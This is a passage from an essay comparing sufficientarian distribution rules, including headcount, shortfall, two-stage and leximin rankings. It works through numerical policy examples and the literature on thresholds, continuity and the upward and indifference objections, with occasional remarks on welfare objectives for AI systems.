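A small transfer shows the same thing. Moving one point from person 2 to person 1 in policy E gives 2, 9, 11 and 12, which is an improvement under the Pigou–Dalton principle. The headcount rule ranks the change as worse, because the number of people at or above the line falls from three to two. The plain shortfall stays at 9. The squared shortfall drops from 81 to 65, so the squared rule ranks the change as better. An exponent above 1 always favours such transfers among people below the line.

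### Welfare above the line

The shortfall rules defined so far ignore everything above the threshold. Adler and colleagues call this the upper-limit version. Under it, raising persons 3 and 4 from 10 to 1,000 does not count as an improvement, which violates the strong Pareto principle.

Walter Bossert, Susumu Cato and Kohei Kamaga, three economists who are also among the authors of the paper with Adler, avoid this with a two-stage rule. It uses a continuous function $g$ that rises with welfare, and two totals:

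$$L(u) = \sum_{i:\,u_i < \theta} \big(g(\theta) - g(u_i)\big) \qquad H(u) = \sum_{i:\,u_i > \theta} \big(g(u_i) - g(\theta)\big)$$

$L$ is the weighted shortfall of the people below the line, and $H$ is the weighted surplus of the people above it. Then

$$u \text{ is at least as good as } v \iff L(u) < L(v), \text{ or } L(u) = L(v) \text{ and } H(u) \ge H(v)$$

If $g(u)$ equals $-(\theta - u)^p$ below the line, $L$ is the shortfall total $S_p$ from the table. The surplus matters only when those totals are equal. With squared shortfalls, B and D tie at 17, and B ranks higher because persons 3 and 4 have 25 and 30 under B, while under D only person 4 is above the line, at 20. With plain shortfalls, A and E tie at 9, and A ranks higher because its surplus is 110 and E's is 3.

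The axiom behind this rule is absolute priority. As Adler and colleagues explain it, welfare below the threshold has unequivocal priority, and welfare above it only breaks ties. One way to formalize this is to say that $u$ is better than $v$ if it is better after every level above $\theta$ in both is replaced with $\theta$.

With a threshold of 10, the replacement turns A into (2, 9, 10, 10) and B into (6, 9, 10, 10). Person 1 is better off in B's list and nobody is worse off, so strong Pareto ranks that list higher, and absolute priority requires the same ranking of the original policies. Any rule that satisfies both principles must therefore rank B above A, whatever weights it uses. The 75 points that persons 3 and 4 lose in moving from A to B do not affect this ranking. Absolute priority does much less to settle the choice between B and D, whose lists become (6, 9, 10, 10) and (7, 8, 8,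 10). Moving from B to D, person 1 gains while persons 2 and 3 lose, and all of these changes are below the threshold, so the ranking depends on the function $g$.

A designer who wants absolute priority has to give up either continuity or the strong Pareto principle. Suppose the threshold is 10, and compare an outcome in which two people are both at 10 with one in which they are at 10 and 1,000. The two-stage rule prefers the second outcome. If the first person's level in that outcome slips to 9.999, the rule switches to the outcome with both at 10, and no gain to the second person could switch it back. Adler and colleagues warn that rules of this kind can produce sudden large changes in policy in response to small changes in circumstances. The upper-limit version avoids the reversal but violates strong Pareto, because it ranks the two outcomes equally before the slip. After the slip, it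 prefers the first outcome by a tiny margin.

Giving up absolute priority is another way out. A weighted rule can maximise

$$\sum_i u_i - \lambda\, S_p(u)$$

where the positive number $\lambda$ fixes how much shortfalls count against total welfare. With $p = 1$, every point below the line counts $1 + \lambda$ times as much as a point above it. Policy A stays ahead of B until $\lambda$ reaches 17.75, which shows how much extra weight it takes to offset the enormous surplus under A. With $p = 3$, A wins until $\lambda$ is about 0.16, then B wins, and D takes over at about 1.23.

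With $p = 1$, the extra priority is constant below the threshold and drops to zero there, while with $p > 1$ it fades to zero as a person approaches the threshold. Yitzhak Benbaji's *Sufficiency or Priority?* (2006) describes priority that fades this way and contrasts it with ordinary prioritarianism, on which priority reaches zero only at a level of "bliss" that nobody could exceed.

Weighted rules let very large gains elsewhere outweigh a small shortfall, as Christopher Freiman, whom Timmer cites, thinks they should. But Crisp's problem returns, because for any finite $\lambda$, enough people who each gain one point above the line can outweigh one person's misery.

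### How shortfall rules approach leximin

With cubed shortfalls, the totals rank the policies D, C, B, A, E, and it is not a coincidence that this is also the leximin ranking.

Take any two outcomes and list everyone's shortfall in each, from the largest down, writing zero for anyone who has enough. Suppose the lists first differ at some position, where one outcome has a shortfall of $x$ and the other a smaller shortfall of $y$. Everything before that position cancels. If $m$ people remain, counting from that position, the outcome with $x$ has a remaining total of at least $x^p$, and the outcome with $y$ has at most $m\,y^p$. The outcome with the smaller shortfall must therefore rank higher whenever

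$$\left(\frac{x}{y}\right)^p > m, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{\ln m}{\ln (x/y)}$$

Since $x$ is larger than $y$, some exponent is large enough. (If $y$ is zero, the outcome whose largest shortfall is $y$ ranks higher for every positive $p$.) For B and D, the largest shortfalls are 4 and 3 and four people remain, so any exponent above 4.82 is guaranteed to rank D above B. This bound is higher than necessary because it assumes the worst case for the other three people, and any exponent above 2 is enough here.

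As with the prioritarian sums, no fixed exponent is enough for every comparison. The shortfall rule needs an exponent of just over 48 to rank an outcome with a million people at 7 above an outcome with one person at 6, if everyone else is above the line in both.

The rules converge to leximin applied to welfare levels capped at the threshold. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* studies this limit as a separate rule, which minimises the largest shortfall from the threshold, then the next largest, and so on. This rule never distinguishes between two outcomes in which everybody has enough, whereas ordinary leximin may. To get leximin over the whole range, the threshold has to be above everyone's welfare level.

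Raising the threshold that far while keeping the same weights turns the two-stage rule into a generalised sum. Once nobody is above the line, the surplus $H$ is always zero, and minimising $L$ is the same as maximising $g(u_1) + \dots + g(u_n)$. This sum is prioritarian if $g$ is concave (each further point adds less than the one before) and utilitarian if $g$ is a straight line. For example, with a threshold of 100, the plain shortfalls are 259 for A, 330 for B, 357 for C and D, and 366 for E, so the rule picks A, which leaves person 1 at 2.

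So a more generous definition of "enough" can leave the worst off with less protection. In the choice between A and B, a threshold of 10 gave person 1 absolute priority over persons 3 and 4. With a threshold of 100, all four people fall below it and their gains count equally. Steeper weights restore the priority, but they must now be much steeper because shortfalls of 98, 94 and 93 are nearly equal in proportion. B overtakes A only at an exponent between 6 and 7, and D overtakes B at about 55.

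Nakada and Sakamoto reach leximin by adding thresholds instead of steepening the weights. Suppose we set thresholds at 7 and 8, count every point of shortfall equally, and use the higher threshold only to break ties at the lower one. The shortfalls from 7 are 5 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and D, and 6 for E. Only C and D tie, and their shortfalls from 8 are 2 and 1. The ranking is again D, C, B, A, E, so two thresholds are enough for these five policies.

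### What the axioms show

The formulas don't give a reason to choose one of these rules over the others. Economists have tried to provide one by finding sets of principles that only one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies.

*Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, 2022) does this for the headcount rule, using a scale from 0 (the worst attainable life) to 1 (the best). Its four principles include two familiar ones, separability (another name for independence from unaffected people) and monotonicity (a mild efficiency condition).

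Their third principle, prioritarian threshold, is that there is some level such that putting everyone at it is better than putting one person below it and everyone else at any common level, however high. The headcount rule satisfies this only at its threshold, while maximin and leximin satisfy it at a continuum of levels. The headcount rule therefore behaves like a rule that puts the worst off first only near its threshold.

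The remaining principle, absolute individual improvement, accounts for the difference. If one outcome is better than another, the ranking must not reverse when one person is raised to the best attainable life in the better outcome, however that person's level changes in the other. Leximin and the utilitarian sum both violate this principle. Both rank (0.5, 0.3) above (0.2, 0.5), but if the first person's levels change to 1 and 0.9, both rank (0.9, 0.5) above (1, 0.3). The headcount ranking can't reverse in this way. If more people have enough in the first outcome, changing one person's level in the second can add at most one to its count, which is enough for a tie at most.

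Alcantud and colleagues trace this principle to Frankfurt's idea that what matters is whether each individual has a good life, without comparison to others. They admit that it can be harsh, since in the example it allows the second person to drop from 0.5 to 0.3 so that the first can rise from 0.9 to 1. They say that anyone who finds one of the principles unacceptable must reject the rule, and they do not offer their theorem as a defence of it. That seems the right way to read the result, because a supporter of the headcount rule is committed to absolute individual improvement, which is far less attractive than the idea that everyone should have enough.

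A threshold can also follow from principles that don't include one. Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, rank allocations of goods such as food and clean water, and replace the two distinctive principles above with one they call sufficientarian judgment. Under this principle, if everyone starts with the same bundle of goods and changing Alice's bundle makes society worse, then no change to Bob's bundle can improve on the result. Together with separability and equal treatment of persons, this implies that allocations are ranked by how many people have a bundle in some "sufficient" set.

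The core of the proof starts by assuming that bundles come in three grades, good, middling and bad. If everyone has the middling bundle and Alice then gets the bad one instead, society is worse off. The sufficientarian judgment implies that moving Bob from middling to good cannot now help. But a good bundle is better than a middling one, and separability requires that improvement to count whatever Alice has. This contradiction means that there can be at most two grades, which we can call enough and not enough.

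The proof also shows how strong the assumption is. Bob's gain must count for nothing after Alice's loss, though one might want only that it never fully make up for her loss. Chambers and Ye examine that weaker requirement too. For two people, with the same background principles, it yields leximin over whatever welfare levels the ranking implies. The headcount rule is a case of leximin as well, because when every life scores either 0 or 1, leximin favours the outcome with more 1s.

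Nakada and Sakamoto connect leximin to the other threshold rules. They keep anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and the Pigou–Dalton principle, but require continuity only between neighbouring thresholds, if any. The rankings that satisfy these conditions are exactly their multi-threshold family. With no threshold, the family gives a generalised sum with concave weights. With one, it gives Bossert, Cato and Kamaga's two-stage rule, and with thresholds packed densely enough, it gives leximin. The headcount rule falls outside the family because it violates both strong Pareto and Pigou–Dalton.

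This result makes it unclear whether weighted threshold rules are distinctively sufficientarian. When $p$ is at least 1, the function that equals $u - \lambda(\theta - u)^p$ below $\theta$ and $u$ above it is continuous, increasing and concave, so adding it up across people gives an ordinary generalised sum. Such a rule has no threshold in Nakada and Sakamoto's sense, since there is no level at which small gains below it outweigh unlimited losses above it. A prioritarian could fairly say that the rule is prioritarianism with a curve that straightens out at $\theta$. Timmer would reply that a sufficientarian has independent reasons for placing the change there, so the disagreement is then about whether any level of welfare has that significance.

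## Is any threshold arbitrary?

Critics of threshold views deny that any level of welfare has the significance these views give it. They call every threshold arbitrary, by which they may mean any of three things. One objection is that nobody can justify a particular level over the levels next to it. Another is that a tiny gain in welfare cannot matter as much as threshold rules imply just because it crosses a line. The third is that we measure welfare too roughly to use a sharp line. An answer to one objection may not answer the others. For example, a vote could settle where the line goes, but it would still seem odd to give a person just below it absolute priority over a person just above it.

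### Where the line could go

The lowest threshold that sufficientarians usually propose is meeting basic needs, such as food, shelter and health care. Robert Huseby places a higher threshold at contentment with one's life. Liam Shields suggests autonomy, so that a person has enough when she can develop and pursue her own view of the good.

Each proposal is based on something worth caring about, but is hard to turn into a number. A person needs less food to survive than to stay healthy. Autonomy comes in degrees, and people who have learned to expect very little may be content with very little. Hiebert (2015), in *Is Sufficientarianism Sufficient?*, argues that no proposed threshold is both principled and specific enough to guide decisions. She adds that sufficientarians have more to explain than prioritarians. If priority declines smoothly as people become better off, prioritarians don't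 have to explain why it changes at one point instead of another.

A low threshold also leaves out people who still have very little. Hiebert cites figures showing that in 2011 just over a billion people lived on less than $1.25 a day, the United Nations' threshold for extreme poverty. If that is the threshold for having enough, a person on $1.30 has no special claim to help. In another of Hiebert's examples, the threshold is 100 units of welfare. Crisp's view gives no priority to the worse off above the threshold, so it would favour raising a tycoon from 5,000 to 5,500 over raising someone else from 101 to 600, because the tycoon gains one more unit. A higher threshold avoids this result, but it gives fairly comfortable people absolute priority over everyone above it.

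Several philosophers respond by using more than one threshold. In 2010, Huseby gave people below the contentment threshold absolute priority over people above it, and added a lower threshold at basic needs to mark the most urgent claims. In his 2020 version, the lower threshold determines only who has priority, and the upper one determines only when distribution stops mattering. This makes the dilemma less severe, since no single threshold has to serve both purposes, but both thresholds now need a defence. Adding more would make each one less important, but each would still need a defence.

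Another option is to set separate lines for separate goods, such as nutrition and education. The line for nutrition may be fairly easy to defend. But an AI objective that uses a single welfare level for each person would also need a rule for combining the goods, and that rule could be as hard to justify as the original threshold.

Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, replies that the objection addresses only one of a threshold's three elements, its level. The other two are the value of reaching it and the principles for allocating benefits above and below it. Sometimes the value determines the level. For example, if being well nourished is what matters, the threshold should be set where people have enough food for that, because more food would not make them better nourished.

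In other cases, we can sort people into ranges without knowing exactly where one range ends. After the December 2004 tsunami, many people in Indonesia, Sri Lanka, India and Thailand were below any reasonable line for basic needs. Timmer points out that dividing a scale into ranges is logically the same as placing a threshold on it, so good reasons to distinguish ranges are also good reasons to have thresholds.

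That is a convincing defence of having some line, but it leaves open how to treat people in the disputed zone between the clear cases. Timmer suggests that we could treat them as below the line, put the burden of proof on anyone who says they are above it, or leave the decision to officials. How much this choice matters depends on the allocation principles. In the example with five policies, the rule that minimises the plain sum of shortfalls picks B for any line between 8.5 and 29. The headcount rule picks E alone only if the line is above 9 and no higher than 10. Supporters of the headcount rule therefore need a much more precise account of "enough" than those who use the plain sum.

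### Choosing a line by vote

If we cannot settle the threshold by argument, the people affected could choose it together. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* examines whether they could choose it without giving anyone a reason to misreport their opinion. In its model, each person's condition is a combination of capabilities, each with a finite list of levels that others can observe and verify. The threshold may consist of several combinations, and a person has enough if she matches or exceeds any one of them. For instance, good health with a modest income might be enough, and so might moderate health with a higher income.

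Participants have "single-peaked" preferences if, roughly, each has a favourite threshold and likes other thresholds less the further they are from it. With such preferences, some voting procedures take account of everyone, respect unanimous opinions and never reward misreporting. Simple majority voting is one of them when the number of participants is odd.

On a single scale, this amounts to choosing the median proposal. Suppose five people honestly favour lines at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 15. The median is 10, and the person who wants 12 cannot raise it by asking for more. If the group used the average instead, honest proposals would give 10.2, and that person could get exactly 12 by asking for 21.

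The assumption about preferences may be false, since somebody might want either a generous line or none at all, because a modest line would take a lot of resources and achieve little. Honest voting also does not guarantee a fair result, since a well-off majority could sincerely prefer a low line that requires nothing from them. A vote can give a threshold the same kind of authority as a speed limit, which is a good reason to follow it but not a reason to believe that welfare above the line matters less.

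### Fixed lines and lines relative to the median

The thresholds so far have been fixed, or absolute in Timmer's terms, because they do not depend on how much other people have. One example is the number of calories a person needs to stay alive. A relative threshold depends on the actual distribution, and may be set at some fraction of the median. Somebody has to choose that fraction, and choosing half the median has to be justified as much as choosing a fixed level of 10, even though a relative threshold looks less arbitrary because it follows from the data.

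Relative lines also give strange results when we apply them to welfare. Under policy B, the four people are at 6, 9, 25 and 30, so the median is 17 and half the median is 8.5. Person 1 falls below that line. If person 3 drops from 25 to 14, half the median falls to 5.75, and person 1 now counts as having enough, although her welfare is still 6.

Conversely, a person can fall below the line even though everyone gains. Under policy D, with levels of 7, 8, 8 and 20, half the median is 4 and nobody is below it. Raising the levels to 8, 20, 20 and 30 moves the line to 10, which puts person 1 below it. A rule that counts people below this line would rank the new distribution as worse, so it violates even the weak Pareto principle.

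Relative lines make more sense for income than for welfare. What a person needs to find work or take part in social life often depends on what others have, so the income needed for a decent life can rise as a society becomes richer. But a good measure of welfare should already include these effects. An AI system using such a measure could keep the welfare threshold fixed and let the income needed to reach it vary.

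### Can a tiny step matter so much?

Even a fully justified threshold might have too much influence. Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, discuss the economist John Roemer's 2004 version of this complaint. Roemer thought that an ethical ranking should have no jumps, so that almost identical states of society are almost equally good. He worked with welfare levels for the sake of argument but did not believe that welfare is all that matters.

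Continuity makes the idea exact. Write $u \succ v$ when outcome $u$ is strictly better than outcome $v$, and let $v^1, v^2, v^3, \dots$ be any sequence of outcomes that converges to $v$. A ranking is continuous if

$$u \succ v \ \Rightarrow\ u \succ v^k \text{ for every sufficiently large } k$$

and if the same holds with both preferences reversed. In other words, a strict preference has to survive all sufficiently small changes.

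The headcount rule fails this test. With a threshold of 10, it ranks (10, 10) above (10, 0), because two people have enough in the first outcome and only one in the second. If both people in the first outcome drop to 9.999, neither has enough, and the rule ranks (10, 0) higher, where one person has 0. Any drop for both people, however small, reverses the ranking.

Continuity is a problem for the headcount rule and for rules that combine absolute priority with strong Pareto, but not for every rule that contains a threshold. Cato and Chung's conclusion that sufficientarians have to accept discontinuity as a drawback is therefore too strong. Their own proof shows that a shortfall rule is continuous if it gives no extra credit for reaching the line, and in a note they exempt Benbaji's version, which does not give people below the threshold absolute priority.

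### Davies and Nielsen in defence of jumps

In 2022, Ben Davies accepted that small differences should not matter greatly, provided that we consider every ethically relevant feature of an outcome. Two outcomes can be almost identical in welfare but very different in other ways. For example, people may have freely chosen one while a paternalistic government imposed the other. Davies concluded that a sufficientarian could reject continuity in welfare and keep continuity in general.

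Cato and Chung reply that his example counts against welfarism, the view that only welfare matters, and not against continuity. A ranking can place the freely chosen outcome higher and still respond smoothly to small changes in welfare when everything else stays fixed. Anyone who accepts continuity in all relevant features taken together must also accept continuity in welfare when the others are fixed.

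Basing the threshold on autonomy does not help either, because it just moves the jump from welfare to autonomy. Suppose a rule first counts how many people have at least 5 units of autonomy and then uses total welfare to break ties. Two people each have 5 units of autonomy in both of two outcomes, and their welfare is 20 each in the first and 10 each in the second. The rule prefers the first outcome. If their autonomy in that outcome falls to 4.999, the rule prefers the second, although they have half as much welfare there. This seems a decisive reply to Davies if the threshold has lexical priority, but a rule that gave autonomy a large, finite weight could avoid the jump.

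In work from 2019 and 2023, Lasse Nielsen questions the numerical examples. He describes a "numbers fallacy", in which critics use "empty numbers" and assume that a person can always have more of whatever the numbers measure. Many important values do not work that way. Some, such as autonomy and reasonable contentment, may be satiable, meaning that a person can have them completely. Others may be all-or-nothing. If the threshold is the point where every value relevant to justice is fully satisfied, it is not surprising that further benefits make no difference to justice.

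This is a good defence of indifference to gains above the threshold. But Cato and Chung point out that a value can reach its maximum without jumping there. Suppose that a person's autonomy equals her resources until she has 10 units, and stays at 10 however much more she gets. Her autonomy is then satiable and continuous. If it instead jumped from just under 10 to 110 when her resources reached 10, and stayed there, it would still be satiable, but discontinuous. Satiability is consistent with both patterns, so it cannot justify the jump.

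All-or-nothing values are harder for Cato and Chung to dismiss. A slightly larger dose of medicine may save a patient's life, and a ranking of doses should then jump at that point. But a ranking of welfare levels doesn't need a jump, because the patient's welfare is already far higher if she survives. Nielsen's defence is therefore much more convincing for resources than for an AI objective whose welfare levels already reflect how people's lives go.

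### The price of rewarding people who reach the line

Some sufficientarians want to keep part of the jump because of lifeboat cases, in which there are too few supplies for everyone to survive and sharing them equally would mean that everybody dies. Davies argued that threshold views can favour saving some people by taking the size of each benefit into account. Cato and Chung show that if the levels describe how much each person receives, this requires the rule to add a fixed penalty for every person who remains below the line.

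Take the distributions (10, 2, 1) and (9, 8, 8), with a threshold of 10. The plain shortfalls are 17 and 5, so a shortfall rule favours the second. Two people are below the line in the first distribution and three in the second. A penalty of more than 12 for each of them reverses the ranking, and the rule now prefers to bring one person up to the line. It is also discontinuous, because moving from 10 to 9.999 incurs the whole penalty. Cato and Chung object that a designer would be choosing the penalty just to get the desired answer. (Cato himself thinks that sharing equally can be acceptable in such cases.)

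One recommended replacement for the headcount rule is Chung's prospect utilitarianism, which adds up people's utilities but gives each utility function a particular shape. Below the threshold, each extra unit of resources adds more utility than the last, and above the threshold it adds less. The rule is continuous and is still meant to bring as many people as possible up to the threshold. But it does so by favouring people who are already close to it, like the shortfall rules with exponents below 1. Anyone who rejects the headcount rule because it abandons the very worst off should have a similar worry about prospect utilitarianism.

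Continuity is also a weaker protection than it sounds, because a continuous rule can still put enormous weight on a tiny step. A shortfall rule with an exponent of 0.1 is continuous, but it too ranks (10, 2, 1) above (9, 8, 8). Under that rule, falling from 10 to 9.999 counts about half as much as falling from 10 to 9.

### Rough measurement

Cato and Chung argue for continuity mainly on practical grounds. We have no precise scale for comparing how well different people fare, so every welfare estimate contains some error. If a rule is discontinuous, small errors can reverse its judgements about outcomes that are far apart. In the headcount example, a system that measured two people at 9.999 when both were at 10 would choose to leave one of them at 0.

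A small error can also reverse the order of two policies that are nearly tied under a continuous rule. But the two policies are then almost equally good by the rule's own standard, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. This is a strong reason for an AI system to avoid rules with jumps, since its welfare estimates will always be uncertain. Continuity helps less when the errors are large, because it only guarantees that a ranking will survive changes below some size, which could be far smaller than the errors we make.

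A coarse scale removes the formal problem. If a person's level can only be a whole number from 0 to 20, for example, no two different levels are arbitrarily close, and every ranking counts as continuous. Cato and Chung accept this solution only for the headcount rule, arguing that a coarse scale would remove any distinction between degrees of shortfall. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* disagrees, and is right about the mathematics, because a finite scale can have many levels below the threshold.

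But this does not solve the practical problem. A system can still record 9 for somebody whose true level is 10, and that mistake can decide the outcome. Whole numbers could even make the mistake larger if they turn a small uncertainty into the loss of a full point.

### The same charge against maximin, leximin and Rawls

A supporter of leximin cannot object that thresholds violate continuity, since leximin violates it too. Leximin ranks (5, 100) above (5, 6), but if the first person's level in (5, 100) falls to 4.999, it ranks (5, 6) higher, even though the second person is 94 points worse off there. With a single threshold of 10, the two-stage rule described earlier has a jump of this kind only at 10, while leximin has one at every level where the worst-off people can tie.

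Cato and Chung quote the economist Marc Fleurbaey's observation that leximin is at least the limit of a family of continuous rankings. The same excuse applies to the headcount rule, which is the limit of continuous shortfall rules as the exponent approaches zero.

Maximin is continuous. The lowest level in an outcome can never change by more than the largest change in any one person's level, so a small enough error cannot reverse a strict ranking. But a continuous rule can still sacrifice a great deal for a tiny gain. Maximin ranks (5, 100) and (5, 6) as equally good, and if the first becomes (4.999, 100), maximin ranks it lower by 0.001. The change is this small only because maximin already gave no weight to the second person's extra 94 points.

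Rawls's own principle also relies more on a threshold than maximin for individuals does, because he has to say who belongs to the least advantaged group. *A Theory of Justice* offers two ways to do this. One is to choose a social position, such as unskilled worker, and include everyone with about the income and wealth of people in that position, or less. The other is to include everyone with less than half the median income and wealth.

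Where the least advantaged group ends can determine which policy is better for it. Suppose three social classes of equal size have average incomes of 6, 9 and 11 under one policy and 5, 9 and 20 under another. If the group contains the lowest two classes, its average income is 7.5 under the first policy and 7 under the second, so the first is better. If it contains all three, the averages are about 8.7 and 11.3, so the second is better.

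An income cut-off creates a further difficulty because people can cross it. Suppose two people have incomes of 4 and 9 and the cut-off is 10. Raising the second person's income to 11 takes her out of the group below the cut-off, so the group's average income falls from 6.5 to 4 although nobody has become poorer. A designer can prevent this by deciding who belongs to the group before comparing policies, but that does not make the cut-off any less arbitrary.

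Rawls argued that practical considerations have to settle, at some point, where the least advantaged group ends. Hiebert takes a similar view of sufficiency thresholds. She rejects them as a theory of justice but thinks they are still useful to policy makers because they provide clear guidance and measurable targets. If practicality can justify Rawls's cut-off, it can also justify a poverty line. But it is a weak reason for drawing a line that gives a person at 9.9 absolute priority over everyone above 10.

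## Who gains and who pays under each rule

People who agree on what counts as enough can still disagree about how much others should give up so that someone else has enough. Critics raise three objections to how the rules distribute gains and losses. The upward objection is that a rule takes benefits from the worst off to lift better-off people over the threshold. The indifference objection is that a rule ignores inequalities among people who all have enough. The downward objection is that a rule imposes unlimited losses on others for tiny gains to the badly off. Philosophers usually raise the upward and indifference objections against threshold rules and the downward objection against maximin, although the downward objection applies to most threshold rules too.

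### Lifting people over the line

Suppose the sufficiency threshold is 100, and an AI system can raise either one person from 99 to 100 or another from 1 to 99. Under the headcount rule it helps the person at 99, because only she would reach the threshold, although the other person would gain 98 times as much. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, calls this inverted priority. Zameska (2020) quotes a harsher example from Richard Arneson. In it, we can either bring millions of people living in conditions like those of concentration camp victims close to the threshold but not over it, or give one person just below the threshold the tiny improvement she needs to reach it, and the headcount rule favours the one person.

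Frankfurt used an example of extreme scarcity to support counting how many people have enough. Ten people have forty units of some resource between them, and each needs five units to live. If they share equally, each gets four and everybody dies. If eight people get five units each and two get nothing, eight survive.

Equal sharing lets all ten people die when eight could live. This is a good argument against equal shares, but most of the other rules also save the eight. Suppose a person who lives has a welfare level of 50 and a person who dies has 0. Equal sharing gives ten zeros, and the unequal division gives two zeros and eight fifties. Maximin ranks the two divisions equally because the lowest level is 0 either way. Leximin ranks the unequal division higher because the two lowest levels are tied at 0, but the third lowest is 50 instead of 0. Every shortfall rule with a line at 50 also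 ranks it higher, since two shortfalls of 50 are better than ten.

The other rules do much worse if the system measures units of the resource instead of welfare. The lowest level is then 4 under equal sharing and 0 under the unequal division, so maximin and leximin both choose equal sharing, which kills everyone. With a line at five units, the plain shortfall is 10 for both divisions, so that rule ranks them equally. The squared shortfall is 10 for equal sharing and 50 for the unequal division, so that rule also chooses equal sharing. The headcount rule still saves eight people, which is an advantage when a system can observe food or doses but not how people fare.

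Leximin also requires saving the eight, but only because four units are worth no more than none. If four units kept a person alive for one more day, equal sharing would raise the lowest level slightly, and leximin would require giving ten people an extra day over giving eight people normal lives. Yitzhak Benbaji describes a similar choice, which Zameska uses to defend giving lexical priority to benefits that bring people over the threshold. A deadly disease will kill 100,000 young people in two days. We can pay for a medicine that gives one of them a normal life, or for another that gives all of them one very pleasant day. Benbaji stipulates that the pleasant days add up to more welfare than the one life. Zameska finds it far better to save the life, and points out that prioritarians have to choose the pleasant days if the group is large enough. Maximin and leximin require that choice whatever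 the size of the group.

This case is a serious problem for those rules, but it does not support the headcount. The cured patient has a strong claim because she gains decades of life, not because she crosses a line. In Arneson's case, the person who crosses the line gains almost nothing, yet the headcount still puts her first. A principle that gave more weight to large individual benefits could save the patient and also help the millions in Arneson's case. Zameska acknowledges that Larry Temkin and Caspar Hare have proposed similarly motivated principles that do not rely on a threshold.

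Battlefield medics treat soldiers who can soon fight again before those with the worst wounds. Segall, in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, explains this priority by the good of the army as a whole. Although the practice can also seem to support the headcount, it gives no reason to think that crossing a threshold is valuable in itself, because fitness to fight matters here as a means to winning.

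Whether other threshold rules escape the upward objection depends on how they treat people who will not reach the line. Knight says that a view escapes if it aims to bring people to the threshold "or as close to enough as is possible". Timmer (2022), in *Weighted sufficientarianisms*, replies that this phrase is ambiguous, because it could also describe a rule that first maximises the number of people who have enough and only then tries to bring the others closer. With a threshold of 10, such a rule ranks (10, 1, 1, 1) above (9, 9, 9, 9), so it is still open to the objection. Zameska's rule has this form. It first minimises the number of people below the line, then minimises their total shortfall, and then maximises welfare above the line. When population sizes differ, it also implies that an empty world is better than one where everyone is just short of enough. Zameska accepts that implication,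 but building it into a powerful AI system would be alarming.

The plain shortfall rule gives Timmer's two distributions totals of 27 and 4, so it ranks the second higher. Shortfall rules with an exponent of at least 1 avoid the objection, because they never favour the person nearer the line when two people below it would gain equally and neither would pass it. Smaller exponents keep some of the problem because they favour people close to the line. In the opening case, though, an exponent of 0.5 favours the person at 1, and only exponents below about 0.15 favour the person at 99.

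### Inequality among people who have enough

Suppose the sufficiency threshold is 10 and a government needs to take five points of welfare in total from two people, who are at 15 and 1,000. It can take four from the first and one from the second, leaving them at 11 and 999, or take all five from the second, leaving them at 15 and 995. Both people stay above the threshold either way, so the headcount and shortfall rules rank the two options equally. Maximin and leximin rank taking all five points from the better-off person higher.

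Taxes that demand more from people who have less are regressive. *Why not More Equality?* reports that Shields rejects Casal's negative thesis, which holds that certain distributive requirements do not apply above the threshold, partly because it gives no grounds for condemning such taxes. Casal thought it deeply unfair that some people inherit contacts and opportunities from wealthy families while others inherit almost nothing, even if everyone has enough.

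Sufficientarians can partly answer this. Huseby, who sets the threshold at contentment, points out that it is harder to be content when many others are much better off, so large inequalities could push people below the threshold. Knight accepts this but replies that the connection is only empirical. Where a more unequal distribution brings more people to the threshold, a sufficientarian has to favour it.

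In Crisp's Beverly Hills case, we can give fine wine to ten rich people or to 10,000 even richer people, and each recipient would gain two units of welfare. Crisp thought it absurd to favour the ten, and concluded that priority for the worse off disappears once people are well off enough.

That conclusion is too strong, because a thousand times as many people gain if the wine goes to the richer group. Prioritarians who score welfare by its square root would also give it to that group, unless its members were roughly a million times better off. Crisp's example is a much stronger objection to leximin, which gives the wine to the ten worse-off people however small the gap between the groups.

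Knight thinks the setting of Crisp's example also misleads us. Money may make little difference to welfare among people who are all very rich, so the two groups could be about equally well off. And in a world with extreme poverty, we may doubt that either group deserves the wine. He proposes a case with only two people, the best-off ever to have lived, one at 999 and the other at 1,000. He thinks we have slightly more reason to help the person at 999. Few of us can have reliable intuitions about lives that good, but the case isolates the issue, and Crisp's example doesn't show that Knight is wrong.

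Knight's judgement becomes more convincing when he adds that the person at 999 is worse off only because someone, now dead, discriminated against her because of her race. If we have one more unit to give, it seems right to give it to her. Huseby argues that sufficientarians can condemn discrimination without caring about inequality itself. Knight answers that condemning the act is not enough, because the outcome is also worse. However, this kind of explanation depends on how the inequality arose. Leximin ranks outcomes only by welfare levels, so it would favour the person at 999 in both versions but could not account for why her claim seems stronger when she has been discriminated against.

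A threshold view can answer the indifference objection by allowing some concern for inequality above the threshold. On Shields's shift thesis, our reasons to benefit people change at the threshold but don't disappear, so someone at 15 can have a stronger claim than someone at 1,000. The two-stage rule, which minimises shortfall first and uses welfare above the threshold to break ties, can also give the person at 15 priority. If its function for scoring welfare rises at a decreasing rate above the threshold, the rule favours taking the five points from the richer person. If the function is linear, the rule doesn't favour either tax, because both leave the same total surplus.

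But a tie-breaker has no effect unless the shortfalls are equal. Knight compares (200, 200, 99) with (300, 100, 100), with the threshold again at 100. Moving from the first distribution to the second raises one person from 99 to 100, lowers another from 200 to 100, and raises the third from 200 to 300. The Gini coefficient roughly doubles, from about 0.13 to 0.27. Even a two-stage rule that gives strong priority to the worse off above the threshold must rank the second distribution higher, because only that one eliminates the shortfall.

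Knight presents this as a problem for lexical threshold views, but it also affects other rules. Maximin and leximin rank (300, 100, 100) higher because its lowest level is higher. The utilitarian sum also ranks it higher, by 500 to 499, as does any rule that subtracts a penalty for shortfalls from that sum. Square-root prioritarianism ranks (200, 200, 99) higher, by about 38.2 to 37.3. A designer who agrees with Knight therefore has to give finite weight to shortfalls and some priority to the worse off above the threshold.

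Nielsen (2017) argues that the objection never goes away completely, because every sufficiency view implies a level above which inequality matters much less or not at all. But supporters of a view based on the shift thesis may want inequality to matter much less above that level. It is not a serious defect for an AI system to give less weight to the gap between 999 and 1,000 than to the gap between 9 and 10.

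### Small gains to the worst off

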